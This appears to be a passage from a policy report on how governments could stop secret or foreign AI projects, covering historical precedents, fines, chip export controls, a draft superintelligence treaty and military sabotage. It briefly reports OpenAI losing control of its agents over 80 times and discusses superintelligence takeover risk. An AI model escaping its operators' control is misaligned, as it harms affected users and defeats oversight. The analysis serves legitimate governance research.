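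The police therefore had physical evidence about four months before the subway attack. They were wary of acting against a registered religion, the evidence was spread across regional forces, and Japan had no law against making sarin. Parliament passed one in April 1995. Police carried out the raid under a kidnapping warrant. Courts later convicted members of murder, and some of preparing for murder by building the plant. Japan executed 13 of them in 2018.

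He Jiankui, a biologist in Shenzhen, edited the genes of human embryos to make the children resistant to HIV. Twin girls had already been born when a journalist at *MIT Technology Review* found his entry in a Chinese register of clinical trials and revealed the project in November 2018. He then announced the births himself. Several American scientists had known of his plans, and at least one had known of the pregnancy, but none had warned the public. Chinese regulations barred implanting edited embryos but set no criminal penalty, so prosecutors charged him with practising medicine illegally. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, about $430,000. China made implanting edited embryos a crime in a law that took effect in 2021.

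In December 2022, Jesalyn Harper, a code enforcement officer in the small city of Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running into a supposedly empty warehouse. Inside she found an unlicensed laboratory. Investigators found containers labelled with the names of diseases such as HIV and malaria, and nearly 1,000 mice. A congressional committee found that local officials had struggled to get federal help and that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had declined to test the samples. The city destroyed them, so nobody can now determine exactly what they contained.

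Federal agents arrested Jia Bei Zhu, who ran the laboratory, in October 2023. The charges concerned the business's COVID-19 and other medical tests, and lies to regulators about them. Nobody has shown that he was making a weapon. American laboratory safety rules mostly cover places that take federal money or hold listed pathogens, so they may not apply to a private laboratory, much as most of SB 53 does not apply to a developer without revenue.

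OTRAG was a private West German company that wanted to launch satellites cheaply on bundles of simple, identical rockets. In 1976 it leased a huge test range in Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and made its first launch the next year. The Soviet Union accused West Germany of using the company to develop military missiles, and several of Zaire's neighbours were also alarmed. Zaire expelled OTRAG in 1979. The company moved to Libya, which worried Western governments even more, and left under pressure in the early 1980s. Libya kept some of the equipment and tried to continue the work without the company. OTRAG closed later in the decade, and no court established that it had been building weapons.

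Officials can evidently end a private project without a law that fits it, but improvising took months in Reedley and led to deaths in Japan. Luck also mattered, since Harper happened to see a hose and He Jiankui's clinical trial was in a public register. A secret AI project needs neither a hose nor a register entry. In Japan and China, lawmakers filled the gap in the criminal law only after each country's scandal.

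### What a fine is worth as a deterrent

A developer that thinks only about money will break a rule if it expects to gain more than it expects to lose. If G is the gain from breaking the rule, p the chance of being caught, F the fine and L all other losses from being caught, breaking the rule pays when

G > p × (F + L).

Take SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million for one violation, and suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of being caught. The expected fine is

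0.5 × $1 million = $500,000.

Renting chips for the training run in the worked example costs $510 million to $730 million. The expected fine is at most 0.1 per cent of that, enough to rent the same chips for about two hours. Even a developer certain to be caught would lose only about four hours' rent.

Strictly, the fine should be compared with the gain from hiding the run, which is harder to measure than the run's cost. Even if hiding the cheaper run were worth only 1 per cent of its cost, or $5.1 million, the fine would have to exceed $10 million to deter a developer with a 50 per cent chance of being caught. If the chance were 10 per cent, the fine would have to exceed $51 million.

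Fines based on a company's revenue come closer to those amounts. The EU's maximum would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, but only €15 million for one with no revenue.

The usual reply is that fines are a small part of what a company would lose. A scandal that took 1 per cent off Anthropic's June valuation would cost its investors about $9 billion. A customer with 100,000 H100s would lose about $170 million of computing if its cloud company cut it off for a month. Executives also risk personal penalties. Florida's suit names Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as a defendant and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). A company can often reimburse an executive for a penalty like that, but an executive sentenced to prison has to serve the time himself.

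This reply is convincing for the leading companies. They have share prices, large customers, and suppliers who can stop serving them, each worth far more than $1 million. It is weaker for the hypothetical Californian company, which has no customers or public reputation to lose. That company could still lose its chips, and its founders could go to prison if they lied to somebody or exported the model. The calculation hardly matters for a group like Aum Shinrikyo, whose members were prepared to kill.

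Large losses can also give a company a reason to hide its mistakes. Suppose reporting an incident promptly costs a company $100 million in lawsuits and lost business, while hiding it costs $500 million if somebody finds out. Hiding the incident is cheaper on average if the chance of discovery is below 20 per cent. If the cost of reporting falls to $50 million, that threshold drops to 10 per cent.

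OpenAI's experience may have taught other companies not to count their own incidents. The company told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, and the figure became one of the most quoted parts of his complaint. He was right to use it, since the incidents affected other people's computers, but a company that kept no count would have had no figure to give him. Aviation regulators address this problem by treating honest reports leniently. American pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid the penalty, unless they committed a crime. A similar rule for AI would reduce the penalty for companies that report promptly and greatly increase it for those that conceal incidents, preferably with personal liability for the executives who ordered the concealment.

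## Stopping a project in another country

No treaty in force bans building a dangerous AI model, so a government that discovers a secret project abroad usually can't show that the project broke a rule. Its police and courts also have no power there.

A project is easiest to stop when its host government depends on the country that objects. Taiwan gave up its nuclear weapons work in 1988 largely because it relied on American protection. The United States has no such leverage over China, and hardly any country has it over the United States, where companies build most frontier models. If persuasion fails, a state can withhold what the project needs, negotiate limits, sabotage the project, or attack it.

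### Denying chips and computing power

US controls on chip exports to China also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, but Chinese companies could still rent access to chips they could not buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips, as data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers.

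In January 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). But in November it tightened the rules on renting chips.

Since 19 November, companies have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide large amounts of computing power to a company with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report, puts the threshold at roughly 750 H100s. At 40 per cent of full speed for 90 days, that many chips would do

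750 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

or less than half a per cent of the estimate for Grok 4. A Chinese company can't train a frontier model on what it may still rent from one operator without a licence.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule counts data centres as one if they share work over a network, which makes it harder to split a training run between smaller sites. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on a Chinese customer after the chips arrive. Most chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, unless the buyer is American. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls.

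The rule could also reveal hidden customers. Exporters must check whom a data centre serves and who owns those customers. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the exporter has to resolve the doubt before going ahead, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). But the checks are designed to find Chinese and similar ownership, so a secret project with European owners would pass them.

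A court might not uphold all of this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had lobbied for the remote-access bill the House passed in January, and used to say that export rules did not cover renting out computing power. The bureau now says that such rentals to Chinese companies have been illegal since 2023.

### Early effects of the November rule

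A source told Reuters that Moonshot, which rents much of its computing power abroad, expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. Moonshot has reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia. That would have paid for 20 to 30 per cent of the run in the earlier worked example, at the H100 rental prices used there. Another source said the rule could delay Zhipu's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, into 2027.

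These are forecasts by anonymous insiders, made within days of the rule taking effect. Both companies were also struggling with American developers' defences against distillation, so the rule does not explain the whole delay. The rule has barely affected existing customers of foreign data centres so far, because operators have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

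Moonshot is already looking for computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the gap with American models will probably widen in the near term, but that China's industry could become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. If so, the United States is slowing ordinary commercial models by using up leverage it may later need to stop a dangerous one. The counter-argument is that nobody can tell in advance which training run will produce the dangerous model, so a government that waits for proof will act too late.

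Sanctions on a particular company are more targeted. In July, the White House accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model to build Kimi K3 and of improperly using Nvidia chips, and threatened sanctions, according to Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic*. Moonshot denies that distillation explains the model's performance. Analysts warned in Reuters' *As AI grows more powerful, a US-China feud threatens safety efforts* that retaliation could wreck a planned US-China dialogue on AI safety, which any agreement to stop dangerous projects would need.

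### A draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a possible agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and believe that superintelligence, AI much better than people at every intellectual task, would probably kill everyone if developers built it with today's methods. They argue that if only the United States halted development, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

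Their draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a five-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4, and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Every group of connected chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept at a declared site open to inspectors. An unregistered cluster of 16 H100s, running efficiently, could reach the lower limit in about a week but would need two years to reach the upper one, so it could not easily be used to break the ban.

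More efficient training would undermine these limits. If the compute needed to match Grok 4 falls threefold a year, a developer could do it within the 10²⁴ limit after

log 500 / log 3 ≈ 5.7 years.

With a 16-fold fall each year, it would take 2.2 years. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods. This is its most intrusive provision and probably the hardest to enforce.

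A country that suspected another of cheating would first ask it for an explanation, due within five days. It could then take the matter to an Executive Council, initially made up of just the United States and China. The Council could order an inspection, and the accused country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. If the Council found a breach, it could demand more monitoring, make the violator give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes.

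The Council can order an inspection only by consensus, so either founding member could block an inspection of itself. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having the United States and China each use their own intelligence agencies to check compliance. Any party with credible evidence may also take Protective Actions before the Council reviews them. The draft relies on inspectors against a small country, but ultimately on the threat of force against the two largest AI powers.

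### Inspection rights that nobody has used

On paper, the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives its members a stronger right to inspect. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any place on another member's territory, and the accused state may not refuse. The convention's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours.

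No country has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, although several have accused others of breaking it. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) examined using the first such inspection against Syria, after a 2018 attack on the town of Douma killed about 43 people. The Arms Control Association (2021) urged members to set a precedent. But a government that requests an inspection may have to reveal its sources, invites a demand for an inspection in return, and looks foolish if inspectors find nothing.

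Inspections would be harder to start under the draft AI treaty than under the chemical weapons treaty, because a single Council member could veto a request. Inspectors would also have less to find, because a developer could send a model's weights out through a cable during the 24-hour wait, even though officials could search vehicles leaving the suspected site. But thousands of undeclared chips would be much harder to move, and their presence alone would breach the draft treaty.

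Inspection rights can fail even when somebody uses them. In 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency demanded a special inspection of two sites in North Korea. North Korea refused and announced that it was leaving the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain's proposal is more modest. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20, a group of the largest economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" at its summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims: that people can control AI and step in when it goes wrong, that developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts check how developers manage the risks, and that AI serves the public good.

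Nothing in that list forbids anyone from training a model, and G20 declarations are not legally binding. A compact could still be useful if governments agreed in it on which incidents and test results to report to one another, since a state could then object if another failed to report them. But the summit is a year away, and Burnham has acknowledged that the world can't wait for it, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The United States' position is also doubtful. President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

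### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals can restrain one another without a treaty. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps by hacking it at first and eventually by bombing its data centres. No state would try, because each would expect this response. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and say it already describes the position of the AI superpowers. Barnett and Scher also think it may be the default, and add that states could corrupt the model itself or destroy the factories that supply the chips.

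Critics, including analysts at RAND and the forecaster Peter Wildeford, doubt the comparison with nuclear weapons. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim can retaliate afterwards with submarines that survived it. An AI project gives no such signal, and sabotage has to come before the project succeeds. Rivals also haven't agreed on what would justify sabotage. American companies have spent 2026 automating their own research, and no government appears to have attacked them for it. Rivals may see no danger yet, may not know what the companies are doing, or may fear the consequences of acting.

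The threat is also weak as a punishment, because sabotage mostly sets the project back to an earlier stage. Iklé expected responses that only restore the earlier situation to deter little.

### What earlier attacks delayed

| Attack | Target | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Osirak, Iraq, 1981 | Reactor that had not yet started | Disputed; the attack may have speeded up the weapons programme |
| Al Kibar, Syria, 2007 | Nearly finished reactor | Apparently permanent |
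| Stuxnet, Iran, 2009–10 | About 1,000 centrifuges | Estimates from almost nothing to two years |
| Israeli and US strikes, Iran, June 2025 | Enrichment plants and other sites | Estimates from a few months to two years |

Israeli aircraft destroyed the French-built Osirak reactor near Baghdad in June 1981. Supporters of the attack point out that Iraq still had no bomb ten years later. But French technicians and international inspectors would have made it hard to secretly use the reactor for weapons. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who drew on Iraqi sources, argues that the attack turned a hesitant effort into a determined one. Iraq moved to the hidden enrichment programme that inspectors missed until 1991.

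Syria, by contrast, does not seem to have rebuilt the reactor that Israel bombed at Al Kibar in September 2007. Syria had built it with North Korean help and could not easily replace it. Israel did not admit the attack until 2018, and Syria denied that the building was a reactor, so the Syrian president could avoid retaliating without losing face.

Stuxnet was a computer worm, reportedly American and Israeli, that made Iranian centrifuges spin at damaging speeds while showing their operators normal readings. It wrecked perhaps a ninth of the machines at the Natanz plant. Iran replaced them within months, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing.

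In June 2025 Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined nine days later. An early US intelligence assessment estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a few months, while the Pentagon later said up to two years. The strikes also left outsiders knowing less about the programme, because inspectors lost track of more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The two countries attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026.

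Attacks achieved the most when a project depended on one building that its owner could not replace. A secret AI project with only one site could be in that position during its first large training run, but not after it had copied the weights elsewhere.

### Data centres as military targets

Iran showed in March 2026 that data centres are easy to hit. It fired drones and missiles at several Gulf states in retaliation for the February attack. Two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates took direct hits, and a drone that landed nearby damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Fortune (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that Iran confirmed it had targeted Amazon, and that the strikes disabled two of the three zones in the company's Emirati region. The outages disrupted banking and payments (Kahn, 2026), and Amazon expected a "prolonged" recovery.

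The strikes are weaker evidence that bombing can stop a leading AI company. Developers save copies of a model throughout training, so they can resume elsewhere after losing a site. If OpenAI had spread a 90-day run over all 1.7 million H100-equivalents it used at the end of 2025, and an enemy had destroyed 100,000 on the first day, the run would have taken

90 × 1.7 / 1.6 ≈ 96 days.

A company whose only 100,000 chips were in that building would lose a year or more rebuilding. Bombing is therefore most effective against an unknown company or a small state, and least effective against the developers most likely to be at the frontier.

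### Whether an attacker could know in time

Israel reportedly obtained photographs from inside the Syrian reactor in March 2007 and bombed it six months later. It knew roughly how long it had to act, because a reactor becomes much more dangerous to bomb once it contains radioactive fuel. American intelligence, however, had little confidence that the reactor was part of a weapons programme, because it had found no plant for extracting plutonium, and President George W. Bush declined to attack it.

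If an attacker took six months to decide, a 90-day training run that began at the same time would finish three months before the decision. The attacker could bomb the data centre during construction, but it would then be attacking because of what somebody might do there. Inside a leading company, the dangerous step may be a few weeks of post-training on chips that also serve customers, and the company itself may not recognise the danger until it tests the result.

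A spy inside the project could provide a better warning, but probably couldn't reliably predict when the project would reach a dangerous capability, because developers are often surprised by what their own models can do. The attacker would have to choose between acting early on weak evidence and waiting until the weights might already have been copied to several places.

Registering large clusters under a treaty would help, because inspectors would know where they were and could notice when an operator stopped accounting for how one was being used. Scher and colleagues add that concentrating chips in known sites makes them easier to disable. A government may be reluctant to register its data centres for that reason, since another country could use the register to choose targets.

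### How escalation changes the choice

Suppose that a project would do harm H if it succeeded, that an attack has a chance e of preventing this, and that the attack costs C, including any retaliation. If p is the probability that the project is really about to succeed, attacking makes sense when p × e × H > C, or

p > C / (e × H).

Let H be 100 and e be 0.5. Against a weak state with no powerful allies, C might be 5, and the attacker needs to be only 10 per cent sure. Against a regional power that can strike back at neighbouring countries, as Iran did, C might be 20 and the threshold 40 per cent. Against a nuclear-armed state, C might be 60 and the threshold 120 per cent, so no amount of evidence would justify the attack.

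If the attacker loses only 4 by covert sabotage, because the victim isn't sure who did it, and the sabotage works a fifth of the time, the threshold is 20 per cent even against a nuclear power. Hacking is therefore a more believable threat than bombing between the United States and China. But sabotage that looks like an accident deters nobody, and a victim that traces it may retaliate. Corrupting a model could also make it behave more dangerously without making it less capable.

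Much of the disagreement about military strikes is over how large H is. Scher and colleagues think that superintelligence threatens everyone's life, which makes H enormous. If H is 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold for bombing a nuclear power falls from 120 per cent to 12. Their draft asks members not to treat a justified strike as an act of aggression, but a government that doubted the danger would see foreign missiles destroying its most valuable industry. A government that accepted the higher figure would have as much reason to halt its own companies' projects as a rival's, and its threats against the rival would be hard to believe until it did.
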